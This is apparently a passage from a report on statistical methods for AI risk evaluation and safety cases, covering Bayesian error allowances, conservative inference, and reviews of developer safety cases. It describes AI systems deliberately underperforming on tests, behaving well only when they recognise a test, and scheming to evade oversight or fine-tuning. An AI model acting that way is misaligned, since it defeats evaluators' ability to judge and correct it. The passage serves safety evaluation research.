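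When one fault would affect every test, the likelihood ratio can't fall below δ. The probability of danger therefore stays above 0.55% however many clean results the evaluators collect, and three are enough to bring it close to that limit. If the system then proves dangerous, there is a 98% chance that the theory was wrong and a 2% chance that three sound tests missed the danger.

The weighted sum from *Probing the Improbable* gives the same answer. If the theory is wrong, clean results are no evidence and the probability of danger is still 10%. If the theory is right, they lower it to 0.011%. The clean results also raise the probability that the theory is wrong from 5% to 5.5%, since a broken test always comes out clean. The sum is 0.055 × 10% + 0.945 × 0.011%, or about 0.56%.

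The ten tests in one simulated office, discussed earlier, led to a formula of the same form, with the chance of recognising the office in place of δ. The evaluators had already identified that fault, but δ also has to cover faults that nobody has thought of.

### Adding a discrepancy term

A mistaken theory doesn't always make a test useless. It may instead shift the score by an unknown amount. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a correction for this problem in simulations of physical systems, and illustrated it with a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. Their model is

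observation = f(x, θ) + d(x) + ε

Here f is the simulation, x describes the conditions, θ is an unknown physical quantity and ε is random error. The new term d(x) is the discrepancy between the simulation and reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated it as an unknown smooth curve with a Gaussian process prior. In an AI evaluation, f would be the score that the evaluation theory predicts for a system of ability θ in setup x.

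*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows what happens without the extra term. A machine turns effort x into work. In theory the work is θx, with a true θ of 0.65, but friction takes away more of the work as the effort grows. Someone who ignores friction and fits a straight line to 11 observations with x between 0.1 and 4 gets an estimate of 0.562 with a standard error of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard error of 0.012, and with unlimited data it would be exactly 0.565, so collecting more data makes them more certain of a wrong value.

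Adding a discrepancy term with a simple prior widened the interval for θ and stopped it from shrinking around the wrong value, but the estimate still missed the true value, 0.65. This is because for any value of θ, some curve d(x) makes the model fit reality perfectly, so the data can determine the sum of f and d but not how much each contributes. An unknown bias shared by every run causes the same problem in a hierarchical model. In their detailed study of the machine, Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) recovered the true value only with realistic prior information about the discrepancy, which meant assuming that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases.

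Prediction is easier, as long as conditions stay similar. With the discrepancy term, more data improved predictions of the machine's work at x = 1.5 but not at x = 6, which was outside the observed range. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction. An AI evaluator could therefore use the method to predict a system's score on another test of the same kind. Predicting how the system will perform in real use is more like predicting at x = 6, because real use may differ from every test.

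Suppose a system scores 60% with a standard error of 2 points, and the evaluators believe that the test is typically off by 6 points in either direction. The total standard error is √(2² + 6²), or 6.3 points, and adding more questions could not reduce it below 6. Now suppose they also test ten systems whose real success rates they know, and the test understates those rates by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the new system resembles those ten, the estimate becomes 68% with a standard error of 5.6 points. When data for such a comparison are scarce, *Discussion*, in the documentation for the statistics package mogp-emulator, recommends asking experts to judge the discrepancy.

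### Giving the data less weight

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, allow for flaws without describing them. Ordinary Bayesian inference asks which values of θ would produce exactly the observed data. Miller and Dunson assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow the model, and ask which values would produce something close to what was observed. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and give the permitted distance an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The result is approximately

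posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ζ, where ζ = 1/(1 + n/α)

Raising the likelihood to the power ζ makes n observations count as nζ = 1/(1/n + 1/α) observations. This is close to n when n is much smaller than α, but never exceeds α.

In Miller and Dunson's example, a coin is fair but faulty recording makes heads appear 51% of the time. With enough tosses, ordinary Bayesian inference gives a probability close to 1 that the coin is biased. To tolerate errors of about 2 percentage points, they set α to 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. The coarsened posterior then still favours a fair coin, however many tosses there are. If heads appear 56% of the time, it correctly rejects fairness.

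For a benchmark score of p, the matching choice is α = 2p(1 − p)/tolerance². If a model scores 80% and the evaluators want to tolerate errors of about 4 points, α is 200. A test with 10,000 questions then counts as only 196 questions, and the standard error rises from 0.4 points to 2.9. With 100 questions, the standard error rises only from 4.0 points to 4.9. For a single score, this is almost the same as adding a Gaussian discrepancy with a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

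Coarsening is convenient when a dataset has many small flaws that would take too long to model. Its main disadvantage, according to Miller and Dunson, is that the posterior is sometimes wider than necessary, for instance when the flaws are smaller than expected. Coarsening is also unsuitable for large flaws. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results may differ from its behaviour in use by far more than a small tolerance covers.

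Generalised Bayesian inference goes further by replacing the likelihood with another measure of fit, such as one that gives outliers less influence. Bird, Williamson and Leonelli (*On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI*, 2023) think that choosing this measure is at least as hard as choosing a probability distribution.

### Assuming the worst about the prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have some reason to trust it before testing, but not enough to justify a full prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the beliefs they can defend, then report the least favourable answer from all the priors that fit those beliefs.

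Allowing for a small doubt can greatly weaken a claim. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) discuss an expert who is 99% confident that software fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and so feels safe claiming a rate below one in 1,000. But the expert has said nothing about the other 1%, and in the worst case the software then fails every time. The probability that it fails on the next demand is therefore just over 1%, ten times the supposedly cautious claim. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until the expert also has extensive evidence of operation without failures.

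Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show how test results enter the calculation. Suppose the assessor has confidence c, before testing, that the failure rate is at most some target g, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding bound b. After n trials without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the bound is

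c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior puts probability c on a rate of exactly g and the rest just above b, because a bad system that barely misses the bound is the hardest to detect.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. A conventional analysis requires 275 million miles. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident. Testing cannot establish a fatality rate below g, however long it runs, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in one.

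Suppose that, for an AI system, g is one harm in 100,000 conversations and b is one in 1,000. The method would require about 750 harm-free conversations if c is 90% and about 5,200 if c is 10%. The rule of three would require 3,000.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares the method with a uniform prior. Under that prior, 4,602 successes without a failure give a 99% probability of succeeding on the next 46 demands. In one example, an assessor who specified only two points of the same prior would need 46,861 successes, about ten times as many. With some partially specified priors, even a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many successes there are. Salako and Muhammad argue that this accurately reflects how little the assessor has been able to justify.

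However, the method guards against a mistaken prior, while the theory of the evaluation mostly affects the likelihood. Bishop and colleagues note that the figure of 4,602 tests assumes test cases that match real use and a perfect method for recognising failures. They leave doubts about those assumptions to expert judgement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes another assumption, that trials are independent, by applying the conservative approach to correlated tests. Salako and Muhammad cite results in which small departures from independence had a large effect.

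### Averaging over rival theories

Evaluators who can list several plausible theories can calculate the risk under each one and average the results:

P(harm | data) = Σ wᵢ × P(harm | data, theory i)

The weight wᵢ is the theory's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that theory. The calculation with δ is the simplest case, with one theory in which the tests work and one in which they always come out clean.

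Data change the relative weights of theories only when the theories predict different data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that applies directly to evaluations, in which one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the monitoring system records it. As long as the monitoring works, both theories predict the same observations, so the data don't change their relative weights. If the monitoring could fail in future, its perfect record so far is no reason to prefer either theory.

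An average can also hide a serious risk. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the probability of harm from an action is 0.1%, 2% and 60% under them, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.9%, but the action is very dangerous if the third theory is true. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions while an AI agent is running, so they look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, whichever that is.

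Their main bound ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it, and then takes the highest probability of harm among those it keeps. With α = 0.05, the example keeps the first two theories and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is 60%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − q, provided that

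α < q × (prior probability of the true theory)

To be 95% sure when the true theory might have had a prior probability of only 1%, α must be below 0.0005. A theory with a tiny posterior probability can then determine the bound and make it too cautious. Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simple game where an agent chose among ten options and high rewards set off an explosion. Over 10,000 rounds, a guardrail with a low α blocked nearly everything, while one with α close to 1 allowed frequent explosions.

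The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. An earlier version of the paper by Bengio and colleagues shows what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and an observer whose only theories with any prior probability are that heads come up with probability p or 1 − p. Suppose p is 60%. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which favours one of the theories by a factor of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. The observer would be practically certain of one false theory and might later become just as certain of the other.

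Unmodelled error means that the theories being considered don't include the true one. Evaluators can add a catch-all theory with probability δ, but it makes no predictions, so they have to decide what data to expect and how high the risk would be if it were true. In the clean-test example, they assumed that every test would be clean and that the risk would stay at its prior value.

### Where a value for δ could come from

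All these methods require a judgement that the test data can't supply, whether it is the size of a discrepancy, a tolerance, a list of theories or δ. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risk assessment for AI, argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts. They have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. Leaving δ out of the calculation is the same as setting it to zero, which is harder to defend than almost any other value.

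Past failures of evaluations could provide a rough value for δ. Suppose an auditor reviews 40 earlier evaluations and finds that 3 had a fault that would have hidden the danger they were meant to detect. The 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 3% to 20%. With three clean tests and a 10% prior, the probability of danger is then between 0.3% and 2.2%. This range is wide, but even its low end is far above the 0.01% calculated without δ.

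No such audit of dangerous-capability tests appears to exist, so the comparison here is with other sciences. In Bailey's data, 2% to 12% of pairs of measurements, depending on the field, differed by more than five standard errors. If one result in each of those discrepant pairs was at fault, about 1% to 6% of individual results were badly wrong. In a dangerous-capability test, some errors of this kind would exaggerate the danger instead of hiding it, which suggests a smaller δ. But records include only the faults that someone found, and a system can cause a test to fail by deliberately hiding its abilities, which both suggest a larger δ. The relevant δ is the chance that the test fails if the system is dangerous, which may be much higher than the average for ordinary evaluations.

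Positive controls provide more direct evidence. If a test detects a planted fault, we know it doesn't make every system look clean, but it may still fail on a system unlike the controls.

### When the allowance overwhelms the evidence

A large enough allowance for error makes any evaluation worthless. With δ at 50%, even an unlimited number of clean tests would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 5.3%. Critics could reasonably object that an evaluator who can always raise δ never has to accept a favorable result.

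Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their argument would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. They also consider the possibility that their own method is wrong. If there were a 90% chance of this, and that the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the best estimate would still be about one in ten million.

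A high δ is a reason to look for evidence that rests on different assumptions. In the running example, the probability of danger is 0.55% after six clean tests that all rely on one theory. It is 0.03% if three of the tests rely on one theory and three on another, and each theory has an independent 5% chance of failing. But the theories could share a weakness. If there is a 1% chance that a single fault makes both fail, and each still has a 5% chance of failing overall, the probability of danger is 0.13%.

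The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments in this way. The first was that such black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that did not evaporate could not lose their electric charge. The third was that black holes that were both stable and neutral would either have already destroyed dense stars or grow too slowly to matter. Each argument is needed only if the previous ones fail.

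### Where researchers have tried these methods

| Method | What the user must choose | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsound argument | δ, and the risk if the argument fails | Collider safety |
| Discrepancy term | A prior for the discrepancy | Simulations of nuclear accidents |
| Coarsened posterior | The tolerance | Regression, time series and clustering |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A few points of the prior | Nuclear protection software, self-driving cars |
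| Averaging over theories | The theories and their prior probabilities | Models of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 |
| Highest harm among plausible theories | The same, and α | A simple game |

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct trial on AI evaluations. Like conservative Bayesian inference, its method uses a set of priors and reports the resulting range of posteriors. For example, suppose a model succeeds on 3 out of 10 tasks, and each prior counts as two extra attempts, with average success rates ranging from 10% to 90% across the priors. The estimated success rate then ranges from 27% to 40%.

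Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the method to several language-model benchmarks. It also corrects for a common error in the evaluation theory, the assumption that a benchmark has the same mix of tasks as real use. If a model fails 1% of coding tasks and 10% of legal ones, a benchmark with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 5.5%, but for users whose tasks are 90% coding and 10% legal the rate would be 1.9%. The method assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents that carry information from one task to the next.

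Some work on AI evaluations comes close to using a discrepancy term. For example, Messing estimates how much a harness shifts a model's score, which is a discrepancy term for a single known source of error. But no one appears to have tested coarsening, or an explicit δ, on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. UK AISI's list of open research problems includes how to choose priors for the kind of cautious AI system that Bengio has proposed.

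Researchers could use past models to compare the methods. They could apply each method to the results that evaluators had when a model was released, and check how often its interval contained the performance that people later achieved with better scaffolds. For GPT-4 Turbo, an interval based on the measured 5% on the buffer-overflow tasks would have had to include the 100% that the model eventually reached.

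## Combining unlike evidence in a safety case

The methods described so far combine results of a similar form, such as several scores or several clean tests. A release decision also depends on evidence with no common scale, such as a benchmark percentage, a list of problems from an audit and an expert's opinion. Developers can combine these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

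*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a pathogen". Evidence consists of test results and other data. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim. Critics then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step, such as the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose. Each kind of evidence can support the claim it suits best, so nobody has to average a benchmark score with an audit finding.

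### From test results to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the model with its safeguards adds less expected harm than a threshold T.

The estimate depends on how likely novices are to succeed after a given amount of work and how long they are willing to keep trying. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer adds this to the time novices need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of would-be attackers give up after one month and the other half after three.

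| | Success if they give up after one month | Success if they give up after three months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
| With the model, no safeguards | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| With the model, if evading the safeguards takes a month | 0.1% | 2% | 1.05% |

In the last row, attackers with only one month do best by ignoring the model, while those with three months get two months of its help. The safeguards reduce the model's contribution from 1.45 percentage points to 0.5. The developer multiplies the reduced contribution by the expected number of attempts and the harm from each success, and compares the result with T.

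Capability tests and trials with people can inform the second row, and the one-month delay comes from the red team's results. Experts have to estimate much of the rest, including how long attackers would persist. An audit can check that the safeguards in use match the ones the red team faced. Clymer and colleagues also list assumptions that no calculation can replace, such as that the red team is more competent than the average novice attacker and that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as in use.

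### Biology benchmarks and a trial with novices

Benchmarks and trials with people can give very different impressions of the same models. In 2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models from that period helped 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

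The results are compatible because they concern different claims. The benchmarks measure a model's knowledge, but they do not test hands-on skill or whether a novice can ask the right questions and apply the answers over a long project. The trial more directly tests what a safety case needs to establish, but with 153 people it can rule out only a large effect.

Suppose that the two groups are equal in size and that 5% of novices would complete the tasks without a model. If a dangerous model raised this to 25%, a trial of this size would show no significant difference only about 6% of the time, so a null result would lower the probability of danger from 10% to 0.7%. If a dangerous model raised the success rate only to 10%, the trial would miss the effect about 79% of the time, and a null result would lower the probability only to about 8.5%.

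The trial is also weak evidence about models from late 2026. New benchmark results can measure how much models' knowledge has grown since the trial, but finding out whether novices can now use that knowledge would require another trial.

### How much a piece of evidence adds

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an argument that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. The method includes confirmation measures, which compare confidence in a claim before and after the evidence. Without this comparison, weak evidence can look strong because the claim was already probable.

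For a claim C and evidence E, three common measures are

Eells = P(C | E) − P(C)

Keynes = log[P(C | E)/P(C)]

Good = log[P(E | C)/P(E | not C)]

If C is the claim that a system is acceptable, Good's measure is the negative logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table uses base-10 logarithms and shows all three measures for a clean result that is ten times as probable for an acceptable system as for a dangerous one.

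| Confidence before | Confidence after | Eells | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.41 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1 |

Only Good's measure separates the strength of the test from the evaluator's starting opinion. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 leaves the choice of threshold for each of these measures to the people writing the safety case.

### How doubt passes up the argument

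Once every part of an argument has a probability, evaluators can calculate confidence in the main claim. If the claim needs all n parts to be true, and the parts are independent, the product rule gives

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The sum-of-doubts rule is more cautious. The probability that at least one part is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each is false, so

doubt ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)

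Barrett and colleagues say that this rule assumes independence, but it holds however the parts depend on one another.

They tried both rules on a fragment of the cyber argument. Its main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Seven parts support this claim. Three are claims about timing: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises its safety case within five more days, and the shutdown takes at most one day. Another three are conditions, one for each of these claims, such as that a rehearsal of the shutdown was realistic. The seventh is the condition that no time passes between the steps.

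With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative probabilities, the product rule gave 20% confidence and the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero. They then asked how high the seven probabilities would have to be, if all were equal, for 95% confidence in the main claim. The product rule requires 0.95^(1/7), or 99.27%, and the sum-of-doubts rule requires 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.29%. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about how a company will behave in an emergency. High confidence is even harder to reach for a full safety case, which has more parts. With 100 parts at 99% each, the product rule gives 37% and the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero.

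Overall confidence can fall less when the parts are correlated. If the same well-run team handles all the steps, they may tend to succeed together. In the extreme case where all seven parts are true or false together, 99.3% confidence in each gives 99.3% overall, instead of the 95% for independent parts. Correlation therefore helps an argument whose parts must all hold, although it weakens a set of tests meant to back each other up.

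Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low confidence in the main claim and largely ignore how the argument works. They still consider the rules suitable for some arguments, including the seven-day example. For others they propose new ones:

- If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, multiply the doubts. Testing that gives 95% confidence and a code analysis that gives 90% leave a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.
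- If the smaller claims cover separate hazards, average the confidence in each, weighted by its share of the risk. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in hazards with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk gives 90.5%.
- If one line of evidence covers everything that another does, use the higher confidence of the two.

They then multiply the result by their confidence that the chosen rule fits. If they are 90% sure that the testing and the code analysis are independent enough, confidence falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%.

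Multiplying doubts can greatly understate the combined doubt. If 2 percentage points of the doubt about each method came from one shared fault, the combined doubt would be 2.2% instead of 0.5%. The rule also ignores how confident evaluators were beforehand. If they were 90% confident both before and after the code analysis, the analysis added nothing and the doubt after both methods should be 5%, but the rule still gives 0.5%. Evaluators therefore need to check what each piece of evidence adds before multiplying.

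### Objections to confidence scores

In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example, then looked for a variation of it that gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the methods.

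In several of their counterexamples, the main claim gets a high score even though one part of the argument has very low confidence. Many methods do this when an argument has 20 parts and the other 19 have high confidence. If the argument needs every part, one failure should be enough to defeat it. Splitting a claim can also raise the score. The plain average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but dividing the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

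Dempster–Shafer theory represents ignorance separately from doubt. If an evaluator assigns 60% to "acceptable", 0% to "dangerous" and 40% to "don't know", then "acceptable" has a belief of 60% and a plausibility of 100%. To combine two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their numbers for every pair of answers, discards the pairs that contradict each other and rescales the rest. Combining two sources with these numbers would raise the belief in "acceptable" to 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

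When sources conflict, the rule can give strange results. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert blames a model's poor score on the scaffold with 99% confidence and on deliberate underperformance with 1%. Another blames the grader with 99% confidence and deliberate underperformance with 1%. Deliberate underperformance is the only explanation both experts consider possible, so the rule gives it 100%, although both thought it very unlikely. Bayes' rule can go wrong in the same way if someone assigns zero probability to something possible.

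Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples do not threaten Assurance 2.0, because evaluators must first judge that every part is true and that the argument is logically sound. Evaluators would therefore reject an argument with one very weak part before calculating any score. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the splitting example contrived, since each of ten small test campaigns would deserve less confidence than one large one. A simpler answer is to apply their own weights, so that if the stronger claim covers half of the risk, its ten pieces share that half and the average stays at 72.5%.

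The first reply works, but it relies mainly on a yes-or-no judgement, which the score only refines. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and see the score mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak points. But Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that people who propose such methods do not usually test them with controlled experiments or historical studies, and worked examples do not resolve that complaint. Practitioners also seem unconvinced. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had negative views of confidence scores and only one had a positive view.

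### Language models as an expert panel

Even a sound rule needs starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried to get them with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead of people, each with one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

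Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated (closer to the actual frequencies) than those of the website's human forecasters. The panel's members also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, but this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

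The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber argument was valid. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the concern that evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues value this consistency, but it shows only that the procedure is repeatable. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share its errors, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single copy. Calibration is also a limited test, because a forecaster who answered every question with the overall frequency of "yes" would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. And nobody knows the right answers for the defeaters. The panel may be useful for deciding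 which doubts to investigate first, but its percentages are weak support for a claim of 99.3%.

### An outside review that gave no numbers

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes what happened when reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and its tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

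*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people, including Barrett and Bloomfield, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their doubts. They then checked its logic, worked out how the model could cause harm, searched for counterexamples, weighed the test results and wrote three opposing arguments.

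The reviewers questioned DeepMind's tests and also its assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They pointed to a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 that crashed 8.5 million computers, and to a software error in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

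For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more probable if it was true than if it was false.

| Ability | Claim about the tests | Claim about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate support that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Weak support that it lacks the stealth that would matter in use |
| Situational awareness | Moderate support that models do not reliably show the behaviours these tasks measure | Weak support that they lack the awareness that would matter in use |

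The gap between the columns comes mostly from the choice of tests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests asked the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers did not count all eleven tests as separate pieces of evidence. A model could also fail such a test because it was bad at using tools. In deployment, it might gain awareness from its memory or from earlier sessions, which the tests mostly left out.

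In principle, the case has some protection against a weak test, because the model is safe if it lacks either of the two abilities. But DeepMind acknowledged that poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance could invalidate both sets of results, so one fault could undermine both parts of the case.

The reviewers gave no numerical confirmation scores because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. More precise arithmetic would also not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if time permits.

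This warning about false precision is fair, but it comes from a single review of one safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to support a release decision or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They also praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

### How a developer weighed its evidence in late 2026

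Anthropic (2026) judged different risks separately when it assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It called the risk from automated AI research low because the models remained much less capable than its human researchers and their effect on the pace of its research was in line with earlier trends. Outside testing by METR supported this judgement. For alignment, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and referred to its August 2026 Risk Report for details.

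In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an outside reviewer that saw some non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was more positive about the evidence in a separate report on sabotage, which its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes as generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

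The August report covered events only up to 15 July. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, could have requested an external review of the report but had not. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least request one next time.

People can disagree about what verbal ratings like these mean. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to its failure. Numerical estimates can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers expressed their serious concerns only in words. Clymer and colleagues have the developer turn verbal risk levels into numerical thresholds at the start, so that it knows what results it would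 need.

A safety case can also be sound without its readers understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents make a safety case weaker evidence that decision-makers understand the risk. They propose requiring decision-makers to explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they do not understand. They have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

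### When the evidence is good enough to deploy

The confidence that a decision requires depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, after taking all the evidence into account. If the developer deploys a dangerous system, the cost is M, the cost of a missed danger. If it holds back an acceptable one, the cost is D, the cost of needless delay. Suppose that the right decision costs nothing in either case. Then

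expected cost of deploying = p × M

expected cost of waiting = (1 − p) × D

Deploying is better if pM < (1 − p)D. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)M gives

p/(1 − p) < D/M

The developer should therefore deploy only if the posterior odds of danger are below the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from a missed danger. If a missed danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless delay, the odds must be below 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%.

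Barrett and colleagues' example uses 95% confidence. If the remaining 5% is the probability of danger, the odds of danger are 1 to 19, so 95% confidence is enough only when a missed danger is less than 19 times as bad as a delay. Few people would accept that ratio for a catastrophe.

The rule also shows how strong the evidence has to be. By Bayes' rule, the developer should deploy only if

likelihood ratio < (D/M)/(prior odds)

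If the prior probability of danger is 10% and deploying a dangerous system is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the likelihood ratio must be below 0.009 to justify deployment. The three clean tests in the earlier example give a ratio of 0.001, which seems sufficient. But with the 5% allowance for a mistaken theory, the ratio stays above 0.05, so more tests of the same kind could not justify deployment. The developer would need different evidence, or a way to reduce the harm from deploying a dangerous system.

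A restricted release is one way to do that. Suppose it would prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous system but give up 30% of the benefit from an acceptable one. With M = 1,000 and D = 1, its expected loss is 0.3(1 − p) + 100p. This is lower than the expected loss from waiting if the odds of danger are below 0.7/100, or about 1 to 143. A full release has the lowest expected loss only if the odds are below 0.3/900, or 1 to 3,000. After three clean tests and the 5% allowance for a mistaken theory, the probability of danger is 0.56%, or odds of about 1 to 178. These odds fall between the two thresholds, so the developer should choose the restricted release.

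The losses are as much a matter of judgement as the probabilities. A developer loses revenue from a delay, while the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will set M too low and the rule will lead it to deploy too soon. A regulator that ignored the benefits of a useful system would set D too low and delay deployment too long.
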